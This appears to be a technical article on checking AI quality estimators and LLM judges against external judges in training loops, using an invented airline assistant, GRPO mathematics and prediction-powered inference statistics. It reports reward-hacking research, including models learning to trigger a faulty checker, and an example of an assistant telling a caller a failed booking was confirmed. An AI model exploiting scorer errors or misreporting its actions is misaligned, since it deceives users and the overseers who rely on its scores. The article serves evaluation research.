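# Checking AI estimates of interaction quality against an external judge in training and evaluation loops

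## Quality estimates, external judges and adaptive loops

Developers increasingly train and test AI assistants on automatic estimates of how well a conversation or task went. Human grading is slow and costs money, so a program usually does most of the scoring. The program may be a language model that reads the transcript, a model trained to predict human ratings, a simulated user that reports its own satisfaction, or the assistant itself. Developers use the scores to choose which answers to reward in the next round of training, which version of the assistant to release, or which situations to test next. Errors in the scores carry over into these choices, so developers compare a sample of the scores with those of a separate judge. The value of this comparison depends on the kind of error it reveals, how independent the judge is, and how developers use the scores.

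### One assistant, scored every day

In this example, an invented airline has a support assistant that rebooks flights and answers questions about refunds. All numbers given for the airline are also invented. The assistant acts by talking to customers and sending commands to the booking system. Every night an estimator, here a language model, scores the day's conversations. Once a week an external judge separately scores a sample of the same conversations, and its scores serve as the reference for the estimator. The airline's judge is a small team of staff who read the transcript and look up the booking. In other systems, the judge can be another model or a programmed check.

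An AI estimator and an external judge both score interaction quality, which is how well a whole conversation or task exchange went, as scored by a stated judge on a stated scale. The name comes from an older rating scale for spoken dialogue. The judge must be stated because no instrument measures the true quality of a conversation, so a check only compares one judge with another. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audit language-model judges against workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations, and measure agreement with those workers without assuming that the workers are right.

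The arrangement becomes an adaptive loop once scores from one round change what the airline trains, selects or tests in the next. If nobody acts on the scores in a dashboard, there is no loop. In a loop, the estimator influences the conversations it will later score.

### Judges, reward models and GRPO

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a conversation and scoring instructions and returns a score or verdict, often with reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own outputs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias left in 21 models, but it also found that some judges strongly favoured one position even though they reliably repeated their own verdicts. A judge's consistency therefore doesn't rule out systematic error.

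A reward model turns an answer into a number for use in training. The classic form, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls discriminative, is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number and no explanation. Generative reward models write their assessment as text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts language-model judges among them, so the difference between the two is mostly in name. The same survey separates models that score the final answer from models that score the steps leading to it. A model that scores a whole conversation belongs to the first group.

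In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common version, and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of answers and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose the airline's estimator scores four replies to one customer 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. An estimator that scored the same replies 1, 2, 2 and 3 would produce the same advantages.

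### Level and order

Two estimators can disagree about every score and still train the same model, for example if they rank interactions identically and training uses only the ranking. An estimator is calibrated if, among interactions it gives the same score, the external judge's average equals that score. Discrimination is the ability to score better interactions above worse ones, whatever the level of the scores. An estimator can have either property without the other. One that gave every conversation the external judge's overall average would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish good conversations from bad ones.

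Lyu and Thompson give the reverse case. A worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none.

The paralegal's judge has a constant offset, the mildest of three errors worth keeping apart. Adding four points to every score removes it. Real offsets are seldom so tidy. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a language-model judge with three human raters who had not seen its scores. The judge gave outputs from GPT models 3.85 on average where the people gave 3.52, and outputs from Claude models 3.56 where the people gave 3.40. So the judge was too generous by 0.33 in one family and by 0.16 in the other, and it more than doubled the distance between them.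 An offset that is constant within each group can distort a comparison between groups. (The judge's order was poor as well: its correlation with the human consensus averaged 0.30 over three tasks.)

An estimator with the wrong scale overstates or understates differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports a judge that ranked program code much as a blind human rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but whose scores showed a gap between raw and refined code 2.8 times as large as the human's. This is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and 20 pairs, and the human's scale could be the wrong one. In either case, a rank correlation alone would not have shown the disagreement.

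Ranking interactions in the wrong order is the serious error, because shifting or rescaling the scores can't fix it. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of rescaling. The paper maps each judge's score c to θ₀ + θ₁c, with θ₁ above zero to preserve the ranking, and fits the two constants on 32 conversations with human ratings. On a new set of phone calls to booking agents, the map cut the distance between the judges' score distributions to between a third and a tenth of its original size. Yet most judges were no better at picking which of two calls had gone better than a rule that prefers the shorter call. That rule matched the human majority on task success in 65% of pairs, while human raters reached 84%. Matching distributions is also a weaker standard than calibration as defined above, because a judge that drew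 scores at random from the human distribution would meet it.

### Degrees of independence

"External" means only that the judge is separate from the estimator, and a judge can be separate in some respects and not in others.

The least demanding requirement for an external judge is separate weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, but models with separate weights can still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better of two responses in 400 labelled pairs. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the standard approximation, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ carry as much information as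 n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The main panel in the same study, five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, is equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of ten, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the equivalent of 2.2 for a panel of nine.

Some of the 0.56 may come from the benchmark, because accurate judges will all be marked wrong on a pair with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues did test label noise, but on the open-weight panel, where it had little effect. It is still plausible that judges share real errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have given the same answer. Provider names are a poor guide to which judges share errors, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends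 measuring shared errors directly, on responses that the model being optimised can produce.

The judge should also not see the estimator's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score. The earlier score was a random value below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models scored lower with the note. The acceptance rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by 22 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1 by 14. The note also included an attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score. On industry data with human labels, a similar note with a wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections. This result is more worrying for an external judge, because its purpose is to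 correct errors.

Using a blind judge with separate weights does not help if both scorers read the same incomplete record. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar et al., 2026) describes a caller who wants to move a delivery. The speech recogniser gets a digit of the tracking number wrong, and the assistant passes the wrong number to the courier's system. The system returns an error, but the assistant tells the caller that everything is confirmed. Judges who read only the transcript of the conversation could all pass it.

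MTVA-Bench, a test of voice agents on simulated calls, uses three graders, each with different evidence. Program code checks the commands that the assistant sent. One language-model judge reads the transcript and the system's responses, and another reads the transcript without being told the task. Mishra and colleagues separate the graders because a fluent transcript starts to affect the judgment of the commands when a single prompt covers both. The separation matters because three of the seven models in the study score within half a point of each other on the task but about 18 points apart on conversation. No blinded human rating has yet confirmed the two judges' scores. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys other ways to give a judge more evidence, such as searching logs, querying medical or legal collections, and inspecting the state of a running program.

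The last requirement is that nobody has optimised against the judge. Training moves a model towards whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train on one judge's verdicts and keep a panel of three stronger models, from three companies, for evaluation only. They call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Yang and colleagues similarly grade the model every 20 training steps with a judge that the training never uses. One reason for keeping the judges separate is price. Their stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the one that supplies the reward, which is too expensive for scoring every answer.

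A held-out reference is an external judge or check whose scores are used only for auditing, never for training or selection. An external judge can also supply the training signal. The airline could teach its estimator to predict the staff's scores and would probably get a better estimator, but those same scores could not then show that the estimator was sound. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that builders of judging systems rarely keep the data for tuning a judge apart from the data for validating it. Using a reference for selection also makes it less suitable for auditing, though more slowly. An airline that tries ten versions of its assistant and keeps the one its staff like best has optimised against its staff's scores. Both kinds of external score are anchors, which are reference values or signals that steer or check a loop. The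 airline needs some scores for steering and a separate batch only for checking.

### What the loop does with a score

Whether an error in a quality estimate matters depends on how the loop uses the estimate. In ranking, the loop compares several answers to one prompt and favours the best, as GRPO does. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant offset or uniform stretch and leaves only the order of the answers and their relative spacing.

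A score can also serve as a baseline. Suppose the airline rewards a reply when the booking system shows the right change. The estimator reads the customer's opening message and forecasts how well such conversations usually go, and the airline subtracts that forecast from the reward. A bad forecast makes training noisier, but it doesn't change how replies to the same message rank, because it shifts all their rewards by the same amount.

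Small scoring errors matter much more with a fixed threshold than with a ranking. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, the judge GPT-OSS-120B was off by only 0.12 points on average on the nine-point scale. But its scores clustered near the pass mark, so it accepted about 78% of the answers, while the workers accepted 61%. Across all 33 judge configurations, the acceptance share ranged from 3% to 98%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that changing the threshold changed absolute scores but barely affected the ranking.

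Finally, a loop may use scores to choose the next test. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge reviews the evidence it has gathered on a criterion, plans the next situation, and decides beforehand what would count as a pass, a fail or too little evidence. When scores guide the choice of tests, scoring errors affect what evidence the loop collects. If the airline sends simulated customers to the topics with the lowest scores, and the estimator wrongly scores refund conversations high, then few simulated customers will ask for a refund and the error will go uncorrected.

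### Two hundred conversations

In one week, the airline's staff grade 200 conversations that the estimator has already scored. The staff and the estimator each rate a conversation as good or bad, and the staff do not see the estimator's ratings. The counts are invented.

| | External judge accepts | External judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator accepts | 126 | 34 | 160 |
| Estimator rejects | 4 | 36 | 40 |
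| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The estimator matches the staff's verdict on 162 of the 200 conversations, or 81%, but is much less reliable on bad conversations than on good ones. It accepts 126 of the 130 conversations that the staff found good, a true-positive rate of 0.97, and 34 of the 70 that they found bad, a false-positive rate of 0.49. With only 70 bad conversations in the sample, the true false-positive rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

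Youden's index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.97 − 0.49 = 0.48. J is 1 for a perfect estimator, 0 for one that accepts good and bad conversations equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad conversations more often than good ones. In the idealised model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of J determines whether GRPO improves or ruins a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) places checkers that are too accepting but still informative well on the safe side of zero. The estimate-reference gap is the share of conversations the estimator accepts minus the share the reference rates as good, here 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

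Some real judges are lenient in the same way as the estimator in the table. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect scorers in reinforcement learning, concludes that judges which grade against a list of criteria err mostly by accepting too much. All five judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared with their panel leaned that way. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge they chose for training, wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria on science questions and wrongly rejected 4.4%. These are shares of all criteria, met and unmet, so the first figure is lower than the false-positive rate would be. Calculated the same way, the figures for the airline's estimator would be 17% and 2%. However, 29 of Lyu and Thompson's 33 configurations gave lower scores than the workers did, so judges are not always lenient.

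The gap is easy to misread because it depends on the assistant as well as the estimator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) state in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the share accepted equals J times the true share of good cases, plus the false-positive rate. This relation can also be used to correct the raw acceptance rate. For the airline, it gives 0.48 × 0.65 + 0.49 = 0.80. With the same error rates, the estimator would accept 92% if 90% of the assistant's conversations were good, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 2. If only half were good, it would accept 73%, and the gap would grow to 23 points.

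In both cases, the estimator's acceptance rate moves in the same direction as the staff's, as it must when J is positive and the error rates stay constant. So if the estimator's rate climbs for weeks while the staff's falls, a steady bias cannot explain it, and at least one of the error rates must have changed. Yang and colleagues use much the same reasoning to interpret their own training curves, but they acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors could be the ones that changed.

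## Theory: which errors in an estimate leave learning intact

An estimator with constant error rates can be badly wrong and still train a good assistant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists which changes to a reward leave which products of training unchanged. More of these changes preserve the set of optimal policies (rules for choosing actions, which for a language model are the probabilities of each possible answer) than preserve the exact values of actions. Similarly, a loop that uses quality estimates only to pick the better reply tolerates errors that would ruin a loop that relies on each reply's exact score.

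### A baseline that ignores the answer

The baseline that training subtracts from each reward can be wrong by any amount. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, and R(y) the reward. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, sample an answer and move the model's weights by (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y). Here b is the baseline, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which y becomes more likely. On average, the baseline contributes −b times

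E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y)

= ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The value of b does not affect the result, but b must be the same for every answer to factor out of the sum. The airline's forecast meets this condition because it uses only the customer's opening message, but it would not if it also used the assistant's reply.

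A bad baseline does increase the variance. Suppose the assistant has two equally likely replies, with rewards 1 and 0, and a single weight controls the choice between them. The gradient term is +0.5 for the good reply and −0.5 for the bad one. With a baseline of 0.5, either reply produces an update of +0.25. With a baseline of 10, the good reply produces an update of −4.5 and the bad one +5. The average is still +0.25, but half the updates point the wrong way, and the airline would need well over a thousand samples to find the right direction reliably.

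GRPO uses the mean score of a group of G answers as its baseline. This baseline depends on each answer, because the mean includes that answer's own score. Before the division by the standard deviation, this dependence only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G.

### Errors that all answers share

To see why a shared offset or stretch cancels in GRPO, suppose the staff would give a reply the score s and the estimator gives it a·s + c, with a above zero and the same a and c for every reply to that customer. If the staff's scores have mean m and standard deviation d, the estimator's have mean a·m + c and standard deviation a·d. The advantage is then (a·s + c − a·m − c) / (a·d) = (s − m)/d, exactly what the staff's scores would have produced. Here is an estimator that halves the staff's score and adds 3:

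| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's score | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Estimator's score | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Advantage from either | −1.60 | 0 | +0.53 | +1.07 |

The constants can differ between customers because GRPO normalises each group separately. An estimator that scores refund conversations too high and baggage conversations too low therefore does no harm here. *Checking the Checkers* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation. An offset still cancels there but a stretch does not, so prompts with stretched scores get larger updates than the rest.

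### Distortions that keep the order

In best-of-n selection, the assistant drafts n replies and sends the one with the highest score. A strictly increasing distortion f keeps the scores in the same order, so the assistant sends the same draft. For example, squaring the staff's scores gives 4, 25, 36 and 49, and reply 4 still has the highest score.

This kind of error affects GRPO more because GRPO also uses the spacing between scores. The squared scores produce advantages of −1.48, −0.21, +0.45 and +1.24, so training now discourages reply 2, which was neutral before. Rounding is a problem even for best-of-n, because a judge with a five-point scale may give several drafts the top mark, and the choice between them is then random.

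Ranking conversations correctly is also not enough for comparing averages. Suppose one version of the assistant scores 5 and 5 on two conversations, and another scores 2 and 9. The second version has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. Taking the square root of each score keeps the conversations in the same order but gives the first version the higher mean, 2.24 against 2.21. An airline therefore needs more from its estimator when it chooses between versions by mean score than when it chooses between drafts.

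When best-of-n selects from many drafts, the result depends on the very top of the ranking. An estimator that ranks most replies well but gives a few terrible ones the highest scores may work well with 4 drafts but badly with 400. In a similar theoretical result, *Checking the Checkers* reports that a verifier's behaviour near a false-positive rate of zero limits the accuracy it can deliver, and that measurements made with little computing power cannot predict this limit.

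### Accept or reject: the sign of J

Many estimators only accept or reject. For these, *Rate or Fate?* derives a condition on J, the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR). Let p be the share of bad answers among the model's answers to a prompt. The share of answers that the estimator accepts, which is again J times the share of good ones plus the FPR, simplifies to

q = TPR − J × p.

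GRPO subtracts q from each verdict and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage of a good answer is therefore (TPR − q)/σ = J × p/σ, and that of a bad answer is (FPR − q)/σ = −J × (1 − p)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ.

To turn this difference into a rate of change, *Rate or Fate?* treats "good" and "bad" as two options controlled by a single weight. With a learning rate η, the share of bad answers then changes at the rate

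dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the share of bad answers shrinks if J is above 0 and grows if J is below 0. At J = 0, the share only drifts by chance. Because of the last factor, a model that never gives a good answer cannot start to learn, however accurate the estimator is. In the fuller version of the mathematical model, which has several kinds of good answer, the sign of J still determines whether the share of bad answers shrinks or grows, but the kind of good answer that was most common at the start crowds out the others.

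In the airline's table of 200 conversations, J is 0.48, p is 0.35 and q is 0.80, which makes σ 0.40. A good conversation gets an average advantage of +0.42 and a bad one gets −0.79. The difference is 1.21, compared with 2.10 for a perfect estimator, so the share of bad conversations should shrink 58% as fast as it would with perfect scoring. This ratio is also the correlation between the estimator's verdicts and the staff's. The sampling error on J is about ±0.12, so J remains well above zero. By this calculation, the estimator is good enough to train on even though it accepts half of all bad conversations.

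This calculation pools conversations with different customers, though, whereas GRPO compares several replies to the same customer. Suppose the 200 conversations were 100 rebookings, 90 of them good, and 100 refunds, 40 of them good. An estimator that accepted 90% of rebookings and 20% of refunds, regardless of quality, would have a J of 0.38 in the pooled table but 0 within each topic, and its scores would give GRPO no useful signal. To measure the J that matters for training, the airline has to draw several replies to the same message and have its staff grade them.

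### Training runs with random errors

*Rate or Fate?* tested the condition on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. The experimenters checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and five runs per setting. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on the first attempt. The false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus the true-positive rate.

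| FPR | FNR | J | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 12.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicts the direction every time, but the equation predicts the speed less well. At J = −0.1 it gives an initial decline at about 7% of the speed of clean learning, yet the model lost nearly everything it could do. One possible reason is that failing models write longer answers, which hit the length limit and get a reward of zero, lowering the effective J further.

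The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because the equation has other terms besides J. When only 13% of answers are good, an estimator that makes only false negatives should start at 52% of the clean speed, and one that makes only false positives at 23%. *Rate or Fate?* instead relates the difference to its formulas for late training, but those predict the opposite, with faster convergence when there are no false negatives.

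The title's claim is that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided J is positive. These runs are consistent with that but don't establish it, because they stopped while the noisy models were still two to six points behind. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that noise leads training to a worse fixed point. The two results are compatible once we account for the KL penalty, a common addition to training that pulls the model back towards a reference version of itself. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, so the model settles with more bad answers than it would under clean rewards. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, used such a penalty and a fixed training budget.

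Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems and validated it on 90 others. The score is the average share of unit tests passed, with a deduction for answers that lack a code block. With clean rewards, it rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900. In the main experiment, they inverted the test results for all sixteen answers in a group together, with probability r. Inversion reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2r, which equals J. The average peak was 0.896 at J = 0.6, 0.880 at J = 0.4, 0.817 at J = 0.2 and 0.599 at J = 0.

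A second experiment varied the false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately, from 0.05 to 0.50, in a grid of 25 combinations. With these errors, a clean advantage A becomes (1 − FNR − FPR) × A on average, or J × A. When the two rates were equal, the peak was 0.892 at 0.05, 0.869 at 0.30, 0.851 at 0.40 and 0.781 at 0.50. Swapping the two rates gives practically the same distribution of advantages, so the grid cannot show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. All 25 combinations also share a single random seed.

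In both experiments, then, the peak score at J = 0 was above the starting score, although the theory allows no learning there. The peaks overstate these runs' performance, since each is the best of many evaluations. In the main experiment, the average of two fixed late evaluations at J = 0 was 0.355, below the untrained score, and scores varied hugely between runs. The rewards also still contained a real signal, because training deducted 0.25 for an answer without a code block and the noise never affected this deduction. Early answers often ran out of space before they reached any code, so a model could gain a good deal just by learning to finish. Plesner and colleagues cannot separate that gain from better programming.

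The same study shows that J doesn't fully describe the noise. At an error rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave a peak of 0.891, while inverting each answer's results independently gave 0.864. Independent errors scramble the order within a group, whereas whole-group inversion leaves most groups intact. Only two runs used independent errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Results for other models depart further from the theory. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The benchmark may have been in the model's training data, or the limit on the size of each update may have amplified useful behaviors the model already had.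 A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the estimator was informative.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the airline knows its estimator's error rates, it can try to undo them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verdict v, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, with

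(v − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The denominator is J. For the airline, an acceptance becomes 1.06 and a rejection becomes −1.00. These values average exactly 1 over the good conversations and 0 over the bad ones, as a perfect estimator's verdicts would. The correction increases variance, because the corrected rewards grow without limit as J approaches 0.

This formula subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both, so correcting the raw rewards this way would change nothing. Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values after normalisation, in place of the usual advantages.

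Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1. For the airline, these weights are 0.03 and −0.97. The average weight is then 0 for good answers and −J for bad ones, which equals J times the true reward minus a constant J. The constant drops out for the same reason that a baseline does, leaving J times the clean update. A small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers during training to estimate the FNR.

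When error rates are constant, the uncorrected verdict also averages J times the true reward plus a constant, so the uncorrected update already points in the right direction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore call the correction "effectively a change in learning rate" in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to the noise-free result in mathematics training with artificial noise. The gains were smaller with real verifiers, and *Checking the Checkers* puts them at 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

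### Errors that belong to one answer

GRPO cancels only the errors that all answers to a prompt share. Suppose reply 1 in the table of four is the longest, and the estimator gives it 3 extra points for length. The scores become 7, 5.5, 6 and 6.5, and the advantages become +1.34, −1.34, −0.45 and +0.45. Training now reinforces reply 1 most strongly, although the staff liked it least.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the general rule that, after GRPO subtracts the group mean, each answer keeps its own error minus the group's average error. Random, independent errors do limited damage. Even when they vary as much as the true scores do, an answer whose true score is one standard deviation above the group mean in a group of eight still gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time, and the mistakes average out over many groups. A bonus for length doesn't average out, because it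 favours longer answers in every group.

Offsets that vary by topic but not by answer still cancel within a group, and do harm only where the loop compares topics.

### Fixed pass marks need calibration

A loop with a fixed pass mark loses the protection that normalisation gives. With a mark of 7, the staff would pass one of the four replies and the estimator (without the length bonus) none. With a mark of 4, the staff would pass three and the estimator all four. If the airline converted the estimator's scores to accept or reject at 4 before running GRPO, all four rewards would be 1 and all four advantages 0. The replies would then provide no learning signal, although the estimator's error would have cancelled out completely if GRPO had used the scores directly.

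Moving the estimator's pass mark to 5 (half of 4, plus 3) would restore the staff's decisions. To find that mark, the airline has to calibrate the estimator by comparing the two sets of scores. Errors far from the pass mark matter less because they rarely change a decision.

### Errors that the model can find

The condition on J assumes that the estimator accepts all bad answers to a prompt with the same probability. Random flips satisfy this by design. Real estimators make errors that depend on what the answer contains, and a model in training can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

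Egashira and colleagues built such errors into an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic sums. Training with the perfect checker raised the accuracy of two small models from about 20% to 90%. One faulty checker also accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". With this checker, the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, rather than simply inserting the word, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

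J never fell below zero in this experiment because the checker accepted every correct answer, which kept the true-positive rate at 1. Training can still collapse. Suppose that 10% of early answers use code and are always wrong, while the other 90% work step by step and are right a fifth of the time. Wrong answers then make up 82% of the total, and the checker accepts only those that use code, so the false-positive rate is 0.12 and J is 0.88. By the theory, that is close to ideal. But code always earns a reward of 1 and step-by-step work earns 0.2 on average, so training favours code, even though correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones.

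The outcome depends on which behaviour comes with the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below the clean result instead of collapsing. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would earn from a perfect checker. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value disappeared before they did any harm. These results come from one kind of arithmetic task, with errors planted by hand and one training run per trigger.

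Error rates measured before training were a poor guide to how training would go. Training plateaued with a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. The checker's false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, which left almost no signal. A checker that accepted such answers on only one side of the correct one started with fewer false positives but did worse, because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English started with a J near 0, but one model learned to answer in Chinese, J rose, and training recovered.

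Error rates can also drift without any exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Its false-positive rate on the strong models was therefore 0.83, so its J there could be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer. But not every systematic error gets worse. The same review describes a set of incomplete programming tests whose false positives did not grow over 800 training steps and did not lower accuracy on held-out problems. The airline cannot tell which case applies from its table of 200 conversations, because the table only describes the assistant as it was that week. The airline needs new grades from its staff as the assistant changes.

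## Statistics: correcting an estimate with a few external judgments

The airline's staff can grade about 200 conversations a week, while the estimator scores thousands. Neither set of scores is good enough on its own for tracking the assistant, because the estimator's acceptance rate is precise but 15 points too high, and the staff's rate is right on average but varies by several points from week to week by chance. Statisticians have two main ways of combining the two sets into an unbiased average. Both correct the average over many conversations but not the score of any single one. They therefore help with monitoring the assistant and comparing its versions, but they don't improve the rewards for individual replies in GRPO.

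### Subtracting the average error

Suppose that in the week of the 200 graded conversations, the estimator also scored 2,000 others and accepted 80% of them. Its average error on the graded ones is the estimate-reference gap of 0.15, and subtracting this from the larger sample's rate gives 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. If ŷ is the estimator's verdict and y the staff's, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected rate is

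(mean of ŷ over the n scored conversations) − (mean of ŷ − y over the m graded ones).

The result is unbiased if the graded conversations are a random sample of the same traffic. The mean of ŷ is then the same in both samples, apart from chance, so it cancels and leaves the mean of y. The method needs no assumption about how often or why the estimator errs, and it works equally well for scores on a scale.

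The estimator's accuracy affects only the precision of the result. When the two samples are separate, the variance is

Var(ŷ)/n + Var(ŷ − y)/m.

For the airline, the first term is 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 = 0.00008. The error ŷ − y is +1 in 34 graded conversations, −1 in 4 and 0 in the other 162. Its mean square is 38/200 = 0.19, and subtracting the square of its mean, 0.15², leaves a variance of 0.1675. Dividing by 200 gives the second term, 0.00084. The two terms add up to 0.00092, so the standard error is √0.00092 = 0.030. The 200 grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.034. Without the estimator, the airline would need 248 grades to reach the same precision, so the 2,000 automatic scores reduce the number of grades it needs by 48.

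In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) reports a larger gain on a shopping-search benchmark, estimating the share of relevant products among the top four results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have achieved. Judging the 60,000 queries cost $946, but 3,000 gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same rate. Once the automatic scores far outnumber the human labels, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

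### Giving the estimator less weight

Subtracting the average error can make matters worse if the estimator is poor. An estimator that accepted 80% of conversations at random would give the airline a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.034 from the grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with power tuning, which multiplies the estimator's contribution by a weight λ:

The corrected estimate is (mean of y over the m graded) + λ × (mean of ŷ over the n scored − mean of ŷ over the m graded).

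With λ = 0 this is the staff's average, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is most precise when λ is Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ) multiplied by n/(n + m). For accept-or-reject verdicts, the ratio of covariance to variance is the share of good conversations among those accepted minus the share among those rejected. For the airline this is 126/160 − 4/40 = 0.69, which makes λ about 0.63 and the standard error 0.028.

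Chen and colleagues show that, in large samples, tuning the weight has the same effect as calibrating the estimator first. To calibrate, the airline would count each accepted conversation as 0.79 of a good one and each rejected conversation as 0.10, the shares that the staff found good. An estimator that scores on a scale may need a curve instead of a single weight. In simulations where human-rated quality rose unevenly with the judge's score, both methods gave valid intervals, but a fitted curve gave narrower ones.

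How much the airline can gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the estimator's verdicts and the staff's. With the best weight, m grades are worth

m / (1 − ρ² × n/(n + m))

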